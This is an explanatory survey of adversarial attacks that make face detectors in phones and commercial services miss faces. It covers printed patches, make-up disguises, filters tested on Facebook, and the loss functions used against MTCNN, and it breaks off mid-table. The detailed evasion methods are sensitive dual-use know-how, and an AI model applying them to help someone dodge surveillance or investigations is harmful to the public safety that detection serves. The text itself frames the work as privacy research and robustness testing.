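# Black-box physical attacks on the face detectors in phones and commercial apps

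## What a face detector does in a phone or app, and what a black-box physical attack is

A face detector is a model that finds human faces in an image and gives each one a location and a confidence score. Phone cameras use detectors to focus on people, beauty apps use them to place make-up, and payment apps use them to find a face before checking whose it is. Modern detectors are neural networks, which are layered functions with numerical settings, called weights, that a developer fits to example images. A well-documented weakness of neural networks is that someone can compute a pattern that causes them to make mistakes.

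A physical attack changes the scene in front of the camera, for instance with a printed pattern that the attacker wears, whereas a digital attack edits the image file. Either is a black-box attack if the attacker cannot look inside the detector. In *Got My “Invisibility” Patch*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report very few earlier attempts at physical black-box attacks on detectors, and they describe the success rate of the closest one as low.

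### From image to box

A detector first shrinks the image to a fixed size. In BlazeFace, which Google engineers built for phones, that size is 128 × 128 pixels for the front camera (Bazarevsky, Kartynnik and colleagues, 2019). Layers of small filters then turn the pixels into coarser and coarser grids of numbers, down to a grid of 8 × 8 cells. Each cell of that grid has six anchors, which are boxes of preset position and size, so this grid alone yields 384 candidate boxes. For each anchor, the network outputs a correction to the box and a score for how likely the box is to hold a face.

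Most candidates lie over background and score low. The app discards any that score below a confidence threshold and reports the rest as faces. Google's default threshold is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to its *Face Detector* guide for developers. OpenMV, which makes small programmable cameras, uses 0.6 in its BlazeFace code, according to its *ml.postprocessing.mediapipe* documentation. Developers can change either number.

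Several boxes usually survive on the same face, and the last step merges them. The common method, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest score, deletes the boxes that overlap it too much, and repeats this with whatever remains. The measure of overlap between two boxes A and B is the area they share divided by the area they cover together:

overlap(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

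BlazeFace averages the overlapping boxes instead of keeping only one. Keeping one made the outline jitter in video because the chosen box changed from frame to frame. Averaging reduced the jitter by 40% on front-camera images.

This example uses invented scores and an app with a threshold of 0.6. On a bare face, the detector places three boxes, scored 0.92, 0.84 and 0.71. All three pass, and the merging step combines them, so the app receives one face. When the same person puts on a printed patch, the scores fall to 0.48, 0.41 and 0.30. No box passes, so the app receives an empty list, as it would for a photograph of an empty room.

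The detector did still respond to the face. A score of 0.48 is well above what a bare wall would normally get, and an app with a threshold of 0.4 would have reported a face in that very photograph. Conversely, a patch that lowered the best score only to 0.65 would have changed nothing that a user could see. Write s<sub>i</sub> for the score of candidate i, x′ for the image with the patch in it and τ for the threshold. The attack succeeds when

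max<sub>i</sub> s<sub>i</sub>(x′) < τ

The maximum makes this hard because the patch has to lower the score of every candidate on the face. If even one score stays high enough, the detector still reports a face. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), gives this as one reason object detectors are harder to attack than classifiers, which put one label on a whole image.

Detectors also miss faces that carry no patch. For a later BlazeFace model, Bazarevsky and Kartynnik (2021) report an average recall (the share of real faces that the model finds) of 99.3% on phone-camera photographs from 17 regions of the world. The model is meant for faces tilted no more than 45 degrees and no further away than about five metres. Beyond those limits, it may miss a face without any attack, so an experiment with a patch has to show that the detector finds the same face in the same position without the patch.

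### Detectors small enough for a phone

Google's engineers built BlazeFace for augmented reality, where software draws effects onto a live picture. Detecting the face is only the first step, so the detector must run fast enough to leave time for the rest. Bazarevsky and colleagues measured 0.6 milliseconds per image on an iPhone XS, compared with 2.1 for a general-purpose design. BlazeFace was also slightly more accurate (98.61% average precision against 97.95%). Besides a box around the face, the model returns six points on it, including the eyes, the nose tip and the mouth. Google still ships BlazeFace in MediaPipe, its free toolkit for app developers.

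MediaPipe's detector is no longer the obvious choice. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou (2025), in *BLINDSPOT*, built a system for the Google Pixel 8 Pro that blurs bystanders in a video when they ask. They compared MediaPipe's detector with YOLOv12n-face, a face-finding version of a popular object detector, which they ran on two software engines. They chose YOLOv12n-face on the NCNN engine because it was fastest. It needs a face of at least about 20 × 20 pixels, which in their set-up meant a person no more than ten metres away, and it could not keep up with 30 frames a second when eight faces were in view.

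Researchers have built even smaller detectors, including YuNet, with 75,856 weights, and EResFD, with 92,208 (*B-FPGM*, 2025). *Weave Mamba Fusion* (2026) compares such small detectors with large ones that have tens of millions of weights. MTCNN, an older cascade of networks on which researchers have tested printed patches, now looks slow. In *The Impact of Image Resolution on Face Detection* (2025), two small YOLO models were faster than MTCNN and detected small faces better, although the timings come from a graphics processor in a virtual machine, not a phone. Fooling MTCNN with a patch is therefore weak evidence that the patch would fool the detector in a phone sold today.

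Some video systems can keep track of a face even if the detector misses it in a single frame, so a patch would have to work more or less continuously. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou's system keeps a record of a face for up to one second (about 30 frames) after the detector last detected it. In the BlazeFace design, a second model can follow the face from frame to frame, and the detector runs again only when that model loses it.

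An outsider cannot tell from any of this what a particular commercial app runs. Ma and colleagues write that companies rarely disclose their detectors, to protect intellectual property and security. Companies usually also keep secret the steps before and after the network, including the threshold. Someone testing a phone can see whether a square appears around the face, but not whether the score was 0.61 or 0.99.

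### What a missed face does to the rest of the chain

In a system that identifies people, detection comes first. The software cuts out the part of the image inside the box. Alignment then turns and scales this crop so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions. A liveness check tests whether a live person is before the camera and not a picture, for example by asking the person to blink. Finally face recognition decides whose face it is. As Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, describe it, the recognition model turns the face into a list of numbers, a feature vector, and compares that with others. A common measure of likeness between two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

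similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Every step after detection works on the crop. If the detector finds no face, there is no crop, so the system can't check for a blink or compare vectors, and the process stops.

Being mistaken for someone else is a different failure, and it requires the detector to work, because the system has to find the face, accept it as live and then match it to the wrong person. The system can also find the face but match it to nobody. Wang and colleagues call any attack after which the system recognises no identity "dodging", and their survey groups attacks on detectors and on recognition models under that term. The two are worth separating because an operator can store the crop of a detected but unmatched face and run it through a better model later, whereas a missed face leaves only the original footage.

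Whether an attacker benefits from going undetected depends on what the system does when it finds no face. A camera that logs the faces it finds and ignores everything else will not record the attacker. A payment app will refuse the payment, so someone wearing a patch that hides their face from the detector gains nothing. People who commit fraud against systems that check faces need the software to find a face and accept it. For example, NIST reports that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, by people wearing masks or using deepfakes, photographs and videos of others.

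Ma and colleagues write that people could use their patches maliciously, to evade surveillance and criminal investigations, or benignly, to protect themselves from companies that collect faces without consent. They also offer the patches as a robustness test, since a pattern that gets past a product shows its maker a weakness to fix. Evading detection does not always protect privacy, however. In a system like Al Aaraj and Markopoulou's, the phone can blur only the faces it detects, so a bystander whom the detector misses stays visible.

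### What the attacker knows

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern computed to make a model err when it appears in the image. Wang and colleagues write the patched image as

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · p

where x is the original image, p the pattern, and M a mask that equals 1 where the patch sits and 0 elsewhere. The attacker looks for a p that brings the scores down.

In a white-box attack this is a routine calculation. The attacker has the target model's structure and weights, so they can compute the gradient, which shows whether making each pixel of p lighter or darker would lower the score, and by how much. They change every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the score, then repeat. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights, so they can't compute the gradient this way. How they work around this depends on what the target returns, and both NIST and *BlackboxBench*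 (2023), a benchmark of such attacks, classify the methods on that basis.

An attacker who makes no queries to the target computes the pattern on a surrogate model, a detector that is open to inspection. The attack then relies on transferability, the degree to which a pattern computed on one model also fools another. Some attackers use an ensemble of several surrogates so that the pattern depends less on the quirks of any one. According to NIST, patterns transfer because models trained for the same task have partly the same boundaries between their categories. NIST also says that the target's inherent vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity affect how well patterns transfer.

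If the target answers queries with scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from outside. Changing pixel j slightly up and slightly down, by an amount h, and comparing the two scores gives

∂s/∂p<sub>j</sub> ≈ [s(p + h e<sub>j</sub>) − s(p − h e<sub>j</sub>)] / 2h

where e<sub>j</sub> stands for a change to pixel j alone. That costs two queries per pixel for a single step, and much of the research in this setting is about getting by with fewer.

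If the target returns only a decision, small changes to the image usually don't change the output. The attacker starts with an image that already fools the model and adjusts it along the boundary where the decision flips, keeping only the changes that still fool the model. According to NIST, recent attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, whether the model returns scores or only a decision.

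In practice, these settings overlap. An attacker can query the target, train a substitute model on its outputs, and then attack the substitute with full access. More detailed feedback does not reliably make an attack stronger. Suya (2023), in *SoK*, a review of attacks on image classifiers, built the best attack so far for targets that reveal only their top few scores, but it did worse than existing attacks that use only the label. Since an attacker can always ignore the scores, this reflects how little work had gone into that setting.

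A phone's camera app is a decision-only target, because it shows only whether it has drawn a square around a face. Each query in a physical attack is a pattern that somebody has to print, wear and photograph, so a thousand queries, a modest number for an online service, would take a lot of work. Ma and colleagues add that no gradient passes back through a printer and a camera, which makes step-by-step refinement on the real target prohibitively slow. The practical way to attack a phone physically is therefore to develop the pattern on surrogate detectors, though the attacker learns whether it transfers to the phone only after printing it.

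### From file to printer to skin to camera

A pattern that works in the file can fail on the wall. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, measured the loss on five everyday objects: a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant. They computed patches against two object detectors with full access to both. Then they pasted each patch into the image digitally, and afterwards printed it as a sticker on an industrial printer that costs about $35,000. The average confidence scores were:

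| Detector | No patch | Patch pasted into the image | Patch printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

Across both detectors, the pasted patches lowered the score by 0.31 and the printed ones by 0.07, so about three quarters of the effect disappeared. With a threshold of 0.6, the pasted patches would have hidden the object in three of the ten object-detector pairs, and the printed patches in one, the cup. YOLOv3 gave the potted plant a slightly higher score with the sticker on it than without.

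Some of the loss happens in printing, because inks cannot reproduce every colour on a screen and the finest detail blurs. *We Can Always Catch You* (2021) found that printed patches were on average 30 brightness levels darker than their files, on a scale of 0 to 255. In *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), the photographed patch was less saturated than the original, by an amount that varied with the camera and the surroundings. Paper and silk also hold ink differently, as Wang and colleagues note.

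Skin is a poor surface for a precise pattern. A cheek curves, so part of a patch designed as a flat image turns away from the camera and looks narrower. The face also moves when the person talks. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019), a study of printed patterns meant to hide whole people from detectors, included crumpled patches because such deformations are hard to simulate.

The camera then photographs the patch, and distance alone removes most of the pattern. In Al Aaraj and Markopoulou's measurements, a face was 215 pixels high at one metre and 23 at ten, so a patch a quarter as high as the face would shrink from about 54 pixels to six. The detector may then shrink the picture further. Reducing a frame 1,280 pixels wide to BlazeFace's 128 divides every dimension by ten, which leaves the patch about five pixels high even at one metre. Light, viewing angle, sensor noise and compression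 change the colours of what remains.

Biton and colleagues measured these changes. On average, 99.34% of pixels differed between a digital patch and its photographed print. But when they photographed an unchanged scene every 30 seconds under constant light, 78% of pixels differed from one shot to the next, so the number of changed pixels is a poor measure of damage. The largest change to a pixel is more informative. It was 221 levels between file and print, compared with 75 between two shots of the same scene.

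Researchers disagree about which step weakens the attack most. Biton and colleagues point to printed colour and noise in the surroundings. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* attributes most of the loss to the camera's processing, pixelation and compression, because its paper printouts looked faithful but the attack still weakened. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) tested printed patterns on model vehicles seen from above. It is more cautious, because its physical trials were too few to establish that print did worse than simulation and could not have separated the printer's effect from other causes.

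Attackers can allow for part of the damage when they compute the pattern. In *We Can Always Catch You*, a pattern that worked on screen failed when printed, but a printed version worked after the researchers blurred and darkened the pattern at each round of the computation. All of these measurements come from object detectors and from surfaces such as cups, model cars and clothing, so they don't show how much a patch on a cheek loses at each step.

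## Disguises and altered photos tested on Facebook's face detector

In the mid-2010s, Facebook searched uploaded photographs for faces so that it could suggest whom to tag. Wilber, Shmatikov and Belongie (2016), in *Can we still avoid automatic face detection?*, tested whether people could keep Facebook from finding their faces. They could not inspect Facebook's detector, so this was an early black-box test of a deployed commercial product. They altered photographs with hand-designed filters and uploaded existing photographs of people whose clothes or hair covered part of the face. They also tried two disguises designed by others, CV Dazzle and the Privacy Visor. None of these methods involved a surrogate model or a pattern computed by the researchers.

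The researchers focused on detection because Facebook could ask an uploader's friends to name a face that it had detected but could not identify. If it detected no face, it generally did not ask.

### Two disguises built for an older detector

Both disguises target the Viola-Jones detector, the usual method before neural networks replaced it. This detector compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles in the image. Yamada, Gohshi and Echizen (2013), in *Privacy Visor*, write one such comparison as

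h(r<sub>1</sub>, r<sub>2</sub>) = s(r<sub>1</sub>) − s(r<sub>2</sub>)

where s is the average brightness of a rectangle, r<sub>1</sub> is an area that is normally bright in a face, and r<sub>2</sub> is one that is normally dark. The detector groups many comparisons into a series of tests and drops a region of the image as soon as it fails one.

Suppose, hypothetically, the nose has an average brightness of 150, the eye region has 90, and a comparison requires a difference of at least 30. A bare face passes because the difference is 60. If something brightens the eye region to 140, the difference falls to 10 and the comparison fails. If enough comparisons fail in one test, the detector rejects the image region, even if the rest of the face looks normal.

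CV Dazzle, which the artist Adam Harvey began in 2010 as a master's thesis at New York University, uses make-up and hairstyles to reverse the light and dark areas that the detector expects. *CV Dazzle* reports that five looks, tested on four versions of the detector in OpenCV, a free software library, hid the face in 19 of the 20 combinations. The photographs resembled passport pictures in pose and lighting, and Harvey warns that different light would change the results.

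The Privacy Visor is a pair of goggles with eleven near-infrared lights around the eyes and nose. People cannot see near-infrared light, but many camera sensors pick it up, so photographs show bright patches in place of the shadows the detector uses to find a face. Yamada and colleagues wanted a disguise that would not interfere with conversation, as face paint can. They photographed ten people without the visor, with its lights off and with its lights on, from three angles and up to 20 metres away. The detector found everyone who faced the camera from less than 16 metres away when the lights were off, but nobody at any distance or angle when they were on.

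That result comes from a test in one dim room (67.5 lux) with a long exposure of a tenth of a second. Small lamps would probably stand out less in daylight. The visor also did not work against professional cameras that did not sense infrared, according to NII Today's *Get Control of Personal Data Back in Our Hands* (2014), an article from the institute where Echizen works. By then he was developing a version that used reflective and absorbent materials instead of lights.

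The designers of both disguises could inspect the detector they wanted to fool. Harvey used a search program to find the images that OpenCV's detector treated as ideal faces. Yamada and colleagues used one trained OpenCV model both to place the lights and to test them. These are therefore white-box results, and they don't show how well the disguises would work on a detector the designers had never seen.

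Facebook's detector found the face in the example images of both disguises. Wilber and colleagues add that it missed some faces in each disguise, but they give no counts, so it is unclear how often the disguises failed. Even occasional failures matter because, as the researchers point out, Facebook needed only a few good detections to begin building a recognition model of someone. Strange glasses also make the wearer easier for other people to remember.

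### Testing a detector through test accounts

Facebook let app developers create up to 2,000 sandbox accounts, which worked like ordinary accounts but could not interact with real users. It also ran its face detector on photographs from these accounts and sent the resulting boxes to the web page that displayed each photograph, where the researchers read them. Facebook gave no confidence scores, so its detector was a decision-only target, like the one in a phone's camera app.

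The photographs for the filter tests came from PubFig, a collection of pictures of 200 celebrities. PubFig distributes only web links, most of which had stopped working, so the researchers recovered just 9,195 of its 58,797 images. They picked 100 of these at random, applied each filter at several strengths, and uploaded more than 19,000 images, or about 190 per photograph.

PubFig marks one face in each picture with a box. The researchers counted the face as found if any of Facebook's boxes overlapped this box by more than 10%, using the same overlap measure that detectors use to merge boxes. They set the limit this low because Facebook usually drew much larger boxes. For example, a PubFig box of 60 × 60 pixels inside a Facebook box of 120 × 120 gives an overlap of 3,600 / 14,400, or 25%. With a limit of 50%, that face would have counted as missed even though Facebook had found it.

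Before any filtering, Facebook's detector appeared to miss three of the 100 faces, but two of those were errors in PubFig's markings. It had missed only one, so nearly all the misses in the filtered pictures must come from the filters.

### Changes to the file

The table shows the share of faces Facebook detected at each filter's strongest setting and the researchers' own rating of how much the filter spoiled the picture for a human viewer.

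| Filter | Faces found | Damage to the picture |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 17% | Low |
| Random noise | 22% | Low |
| Blur around the eyes | 30% | Low |
| White bar over the eyes | 2% | Medium |
| Black bar over the eyes | 21% | Medium |
| Blur | 37% | Medium |
| Dark "leopard spots" on the face | 1% | High |
| Rotation | 1% | High |
| Warp | 1% | High |
| Swirl | 34% | High |
| Darkening | 94% | High |

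The noise filter changes the brightness of every pixel by a random amount, typically about 50 levels out of 255 at the strongest setting. At that setting, Facebook's detector missed almost four in five faces, although people could still see them with little trouble. The detector found 94% of faces in nearly black pictures, where people struggle to see them. Wilber and colleagues note that detection software commonly corrects the contrast of pictures that are too dark or too bright.

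A white bar over the eyes hid faces from the detector far better than a black one. The researchers suggest that the detector relied on the shadows around the eyes, which only the white bar removes, but they could not check this without access to the model. If they are right, Facebook's detector used one of the cues that CV Dazzle and the Privacy Visor were meant to disturb.

The leopard spots also show that the type of spot matters, as well as how much skin is covered. Small, sharp spots over 40% of the face hid almost every face from Facebook's detector, though people could still make out the face reasonably well. Larger, blurred spots left most faces detectable.

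With only 100 photographs, a rate near 20% is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way. The results for compression, noise and the black bar are too close to rank, but the gap between the white and black bars is too large to be chance. The damage ratings are weaker evidence because they are the researchers' subjective judgements.

These filters are not physical attacks, because the person who uploads the picture has to apply them to the file. Someone photographed by a stranger in the street can't control whether that happens, and Wilber and colleagues point out that even friends have little reason to spoil their own pictures.

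### Scarves, hats and sunglasses

To test changes that the subject can make, the researchers uploaded photographs from two existing collections and compared uncovered faces with partly covered ones. ARFace contains laboratory pictures of 135 people, and UMB-DB contains pictures of 143.

| Collection and condition | Photographs | Faces found |
|---|---|---|
| ARFace, uncovered | 417 | 99.5% |
| ARFace, sunglasses | 417 | 96.4% |
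| ARFace, scarf | 417 | 88.0% |
| UMB-DB, uncovered | 883 | 99.8% |
| UMB-DB, hat | 183 | 94.5% |
| UMB-DB, hair over the face | 33 | 90.9% |
| UMB-DB, scarf | 151 | 57.0% |

Scarves had the largest effect, but the effect varied widely between the collections. Facebook missed the face in about 50 of ARFace's 417 scarf photographs and about 65 of UMB-DB's 151. Wilber and colleagues suggest this may be because the scarves in UMB-DB usually cover the nose as well as the mouth, or because the people wearing them more often have their eyes closed. Since both differences occur together, the figures don't show how much of the effect comes from the scarves and how much from the closed eyes.

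A third collection, COFW, labels the covered points on each face. Facebook's detector found 97.8% of the faces in COFW's 1,345 training photographs and missed 30. When something covered the tip of the nose, the detector found only 61.9%. Covering the mouth also lowered detection more than covering the eyes did. However, an object in front of the nose often hides much of the rest of the face, so this doesn't show that the nose itself matters most.

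Sunglasses rarely hid a face from Facebook's detector, which missed only about 15 of ARFace's 417 sunglasses photographs. In the filter test, the thickest black bar hid 79 of 100 faces. The two tests used different photographs, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that drawing a flat bar on a photograph is a poor way to predict how an object worn on the face will affect detection. The detector may also have learned from many pictures of people in sunglasses. Echizen (2012), in *Privacy Protection Techniques Using Differences in Human and Device Sensitivity*, reports that Google's Picasa photo software recognised a person in all five kinds of sunglasses he tried.

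These photographs are closer to a physical attack than the filtered ones, because the covering was present when each photo was taken. But the photographers wanted a varied collection of faces, and the people in the pictures were not testing disguises on Facebook. Most people in ARFace appear several times in each condition, so the 417 photographs are not independent tests.

The scarf photographs show that covering skin can be enough to make a commercial detector miss a face. A printed patch also covers skin, so a fair test of a computed pattern needs a control patch of the same size with a random, unoptimised pattern.

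### What has happened since 2016

In 2019, after a lawsuit in Illinois, Facebook stopped suggesting friends to tag, according to DW's *Facebook to end its facial recognition system*. Two years later, it announced that it would shut down the whole recognition system. Pesenti (2021), in *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, wrote that the company would delete more than a billion people's face templates, the stored data it used to identify them. Facebook's automatic image descriptions for blind users would still give the number of people in a photo, so some form of detection continued, though Pesenti does not specify whether it looks for faces or whole people.

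Facebook's parent company, Meta, has since explored face recognition for smart glasses under the name NameTag. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* that *WIRED* found inactive code for it in a Meta app in June 2026, and that Meta removed the code a day later. Two families sued in September, alleging that Meta had used Facebook and Instagram photographs to build the system. Meta calls the suit meritless and says it has shipped nothing to consumers and made no final decision, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Hit With Class-Action Lawsuit For Allegedly Using Instagram Photos* (2026).

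The original CV Dazzle looks are also out of date. Harvey has advised against using them since 2016, because by then security systems had moved from Viola-Jones to neural networks. He designed two new looks to evade neural networks in 2020, but his table of results covers only the first five looks.

In *Novel AI Camera Camouflage* (December 2024), Noever and McKee tested hand-made disguises on BetaFaceAPI, a commercial online service. They submitted several older disguises, including CV Dazzle, and it found a face in all of them. They then tried a less conspicuous disguise, dark lines painted on parts of the face that many systems use as reference points. BetaFaceAPI found no face in their main example. Removing the paint from the cheeks made no difference, but the service found the face again once they removed the lines near the brow.

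This is thin evidence. An image generator produced the face in the main example, so nobody wore the paint or photographed it. The man in the picture has a beard and the frame crops his jaw, which may be why the brow mattered so much. Noever and McKee also wrote a program that draws 15 random shapes over a face and keeps the versions that OpenCV's old Viola-Jones detector misses. They don't report how many versions the program had to try or a success rate for any of their methods.

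Their other method alters the file. A PNG image can store a transparency value α for each pixel as well as a colour c, and a screen with background colour b shows the mixture

shown = αc + (1 − α)b

Software that ignores an image's transparency values (α) reads only its stored colors (c), so a file can show a person an ordinary face while the software reads the painted one. Microsoft's Bing Visual Search returned similar faces for the original file and no matches for the altered one. This does not prove that a detector missed the face, because a later step may have failed. The trick works only on image files, because a camera pointed at a real face records no hidden layer.

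Noever and McKee acknowledge that the OpenCV detector is outdated and that they did not test video. They leave for later work whether their disguises would fool MTCNN, RetinaFace or YOLO, neural-network detectors that researchers can run and inspect on their own computers.

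## Patches computed on detectors whose weights are public

Anyone can download MTCNN and its weights, so an attacker can compute the gradient directly. Two papers from 2019 describe white-box attacks of this kind on face detectors. *Real-world adversarial attack on MTCNN face detection system* (Kaziakhmedov, Kireev and colleagues) describes printed patterns worn on the cheeks or on a surgical mask. *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* (Yang and colleagues) presents a single pattern meant to work on anybody's face, tested only in image files. Neither paper tests its patches on a black-box detector, though later black-box attacks use many of the same methods.

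### Three networks in a row

MTCNN, short for multi-task cascaded convolutional networks, passes an image through three neural networks in turn. The first, P-Net, scans it for regions that might contain a face. Non-maximum suppression removes most of the overlapping boxes, and the second network, R-Net, rescores the remaining regions and corrects their boxes. The third, O-Net, makes the final decision and marks points such as the eyes. A region that scores below a network's threshold goes no further, as in the Viola-Jones detector. Kaziakhmedov and colleagues used the common thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7 for the three networks.

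P-Net is a small network that checks one 12 × 12 pixel square at a time for a face. To find larger faces, MTCNN gives it a pyramid, a series of progressively smaller copies of the image. Each copy is usually 0.709 times as wide as the one before, which roughly halves the area. With this experiment's settings, a picture 720 pixels high gives eleven copies.

A face 180 pixels wide must be shrunk about fifteenfold to fit P-Net's square, which reduces a 45-pixel-wide patch on that face to three pixels. Kaziakhmedov and colleagues therefore expected MTCNN to resist small marks on the face. They knew of no earlier published attack on MTCNN and suspected that the cascade was the reason.

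### Why they attacked only the first network

Kaziakhmedov and colleagues considered attacking P-Net's face scores, P-Net's box corrections, O-Net's output or the whole cascade. They chose P-Net's face scores as the least demanding option. Computing a gradient through the whole cascade is difficult because the software either keeps or deletes each box between networks. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change that choice, so the gradient gives no direction to follow.

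Blocking P-Net is enough to hide a face, because R-Net and O-Net only process regions that P-Net has passed. But if P-Net passes even one good crop of the face, the two later networks can still accept it, since the attack is not designed to lower their scores.

*Simultaneous Adversarial Attacks On Multiple Face Recognition System Components* (2023) describes an attack with the opposite aim, impersonation, which works only if the detector still finds the face. The attack raises P-Net's face score while changing the image to match another person, and it too requires access only to P-Net. This is more surprising than the 2019 result, because the face must also pass R-Net and O-Net to be detected.

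Running the calculation on every copy in the pyramid would have taken too much computing power, so Kaziakhmedov and colleagues used three. They ran an image through P-Net, looked at the crops it passed to R-Net from each copy, and chose by eye the copy that contributed most to detecting the face. They then added two more sizes, either by taking the next larger and next smaller copies in the pyramid or by making new copies slightly larger and slightly smaller than the chosen one.

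### A loss with three parts

The calculation lowers a single number, the loss, by changing the pixels of the patch. It adds up three kinds of cost:

L = F<sub>1</sub> + F<sub>2</sub> + F<sub>3</sub> + α TV + β B

F<sub>1</sub>, F<sub>2</sub> and F<sub>3</sub> measure P-Net's face scores at the three chosen sizes. P-Net produces many scores at each size, and the researchers tried two ways of combining them. One takes the largest score, and the other takes the square root of the sum of the squared scores. The two worked about equally well.

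TV stands for total variation, a measure of how much neighbouring pixels differ. Ma and colleagues, who use the same term in their 2025 attack, write it as

TV = Σ<sub>i,j</sub> √[(p<sub>i,j</sub> − p<sub>i+1,j</sub>)² + (p<sub>i,j</sub> − p<sub>i,j+1</sub>)²]

where p<sub>i,j</sub> is the brightness of the pixel in row i and column j, from 0 for black to 1 for white. A pixel in a plain grey area adds nothing. A white pixel with black neighbours below it and to its right adds √2, or about 1.41. Kaziakhmedov and colleagues included this term to get better-looking patterns, without noise or sharp changes. Smooth patterns also survive shrinking better. When software shrinks an image, it typically averages neighbouring pixels, so a fine checkerboard can turn into flat grey before it reaches P-Net.

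B is a penalty on black:

B = Σ<sub>i,j</sub> (1 − p<sub>i,j</sub>)

The researchers suggest an optional penalty for the surgical mask, where a patch with less black looks less unusual. The penalty is 0 for a white pixel and 1 for a black one. They set the weights α and β by trial and error and say that the right values depend on the case. Keeping the patch smooth and pale leaves less room to lower the face scores.

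The patterns were greyscale, and an ordinary black-and-white printer was enough to produce them. That avoids errors in printed colour.

### Expectation over transformation

A pattern that fools P-Net in one photograph may fail when the wearer turns their head. Kaziakhmedov and colleagues therefore used expectation over transformation, a method introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017). It computes a pattern that works on average across many views of a scene, whereas earlier methods used a single image.

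Athalye and colleagues wanted an image classifier to give an object a particular wrong label, y. They searched for an altered version x′ of the original x that maximises

E<sub>t∼T</sub>[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ E<sub>t∼T</sub>[d(t(x′), t(x))]

T is a range of changes to the view, such as rotation, distance and lighting, and t is one change drawn at random from that range. E is the average over all such draws. The first term is large when the classifier gives the wrong label a high probability. The second measures how different the altered object looks from the original, and λ sets how much that difference counts. The program can't average over every possible view, so it draws new ones at each step and averages the gradient over them.

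To hide a face, the attacker needs a pattern p that makes the average face score as low as possible:

min<sub>p</sub> E<sub>t∼T</sub>[s(t(p))]

where t(p) is a photograph of the face with the patch on it under conditions t, and s is the detector's face score.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one pattern gives a detection score of 0.05 when the wearer faces the camera, 0.90 when they turn their head and 0.85 in dim light, while a second gives 0.45, 0.50 and 0.40. A calculation that used only the front view would choose the first pattern, but expectation over transformation would choose the second because its average score is 0.45, compared with 0.60 for the first. With a detection threshold of 0.6, the second pattern hides the face in all three cases and the first in only one.

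Athalye and colleagues tested their method on printed objects as well as on a computer. They 3D-printed a turtle patterned to make a classifier label it a rifle, and took 100 photographs from different viewpoints. The classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 and a turtle in only two. A baseball designed to pass for an espresso did so in 59 of 100 photographs. For these objects, they simulated camera noise and printing errors as well as changes in lighting and viewpoint. They found that making a pattern work under a wider range of conditions generally requires a more visible change to the object. Because they had full access to the classifier, their results show that a pattern can keep working when the viewpoint changes, but don't show whether it can fool a different model.

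Kaziakhmedov and colleagues used a simpler version of the method. They photographed the head in different positions and in slightly different light, so the patch appeared at different sizes and brightness levels. They then computed one pattern to lower the loss across the whole batch.

To place the flat pattern realistically in each photograph, they used a projective map, the standard formula for how a flat surface looks from an angle. It moves a point (x, y) on the patch to a point (u, v) in the photograph:

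u = (ax + by + c) / (gx + hy + 1)

v = (dx + ey + f) / (gx + hy + 1)

The formula has eight unknown coefficients, a to h. Each corner of the patch gives two equations, so the four corners are enough to find all eight. A cheek is curved, so the researchers divided the surface into a grid of small rectangles and calculated the map for each one.

### Tests with cheek patches and a surgical mask

Kaziakhmedov and colleagues recorded videos of two set-ups, a patch on each cheek and patches on a surgical mask, at close, middle and far positions. They measured how often MTCNN missed the face, using 1,000 frames for each of several pyramid step factors. The step factor determines the sizes of the image copies that P-Net receives, so varying it tested whether the pattern depended on one exact pyramid.

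MTCNN missed the face significantly more often with the patches in both set-ups. The researchers give the rates only in a graph. They also describe no test with a random patch, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the pattern. The missing test matters most for the surgical mask, which covers the nose and mouth, as did many of the scarves that hid faces from Facebook's detector.

Kaziakhmedov and colleagues say that the patches did not transfer well to people outside the training photographs. They had computed each pattern for particular faces, so the calculation did not favour patterns that would also work on others. Ma and colleagues say that the attack would fail against a detector whose workings the attacker does not know, although they later used MTCNN as one of their own surrogates.

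### One pattern for every face

Yang and colleagues wanted a universal patch, a single pattern that hides faces not used to compute it. They computed it on the training photographs of WIDER FACE, a public collection in which each face is marked with a box, and tested it on a separate set from the same collection, which has Easy, Medium and Hard subsets.

Their main target was a detector they call the Single Level Network, or SLN. It places square anchors of four sizes, from 16 to 128 pixels wide, at every fourth pixel in each direction. A 640 × 640 image therefore has 160 × 160 × 4 = 102,400 candidate boxes.

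In each training image, the program pastes the same pattern onto every face. If the box around a face has width w and height h, each side of the patch measures 0.5√(wh), so the patch always covers a quarter of the box. In the standard set-up, it sits at the top centre. The detector's weights stay fixed, and the program changes only the pixels of the pattern P, so as to increase

L(P) = −(1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> log S<sub>i</sub>

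where S<sub>i</sub> is the face score of anchor i and N is the number of anchors included. An anchor with a score of 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the sum, one with 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with 0.01 adds 4.61. The loss therefore increases as the detector becomes less sure that it has found a face. Every training face contributes to the same sum, so a change to the pattern that helps on one face but does harm on most others brings no gain.

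The basic method, Patch-IoU, includes only anchors that overlap a real face by more than 0.6, measured as intersection over union (IoU). SLN was trained to label these same anchors as faces.

### How much comes from covering the face

Yang and colleagues also tested unoptimised patches to control for the effect of covering the face. The table gives recall, the share of real faces that SLN found with a score above 0.99.

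| Patch | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 73.4% | 62.4% | 27.9% |
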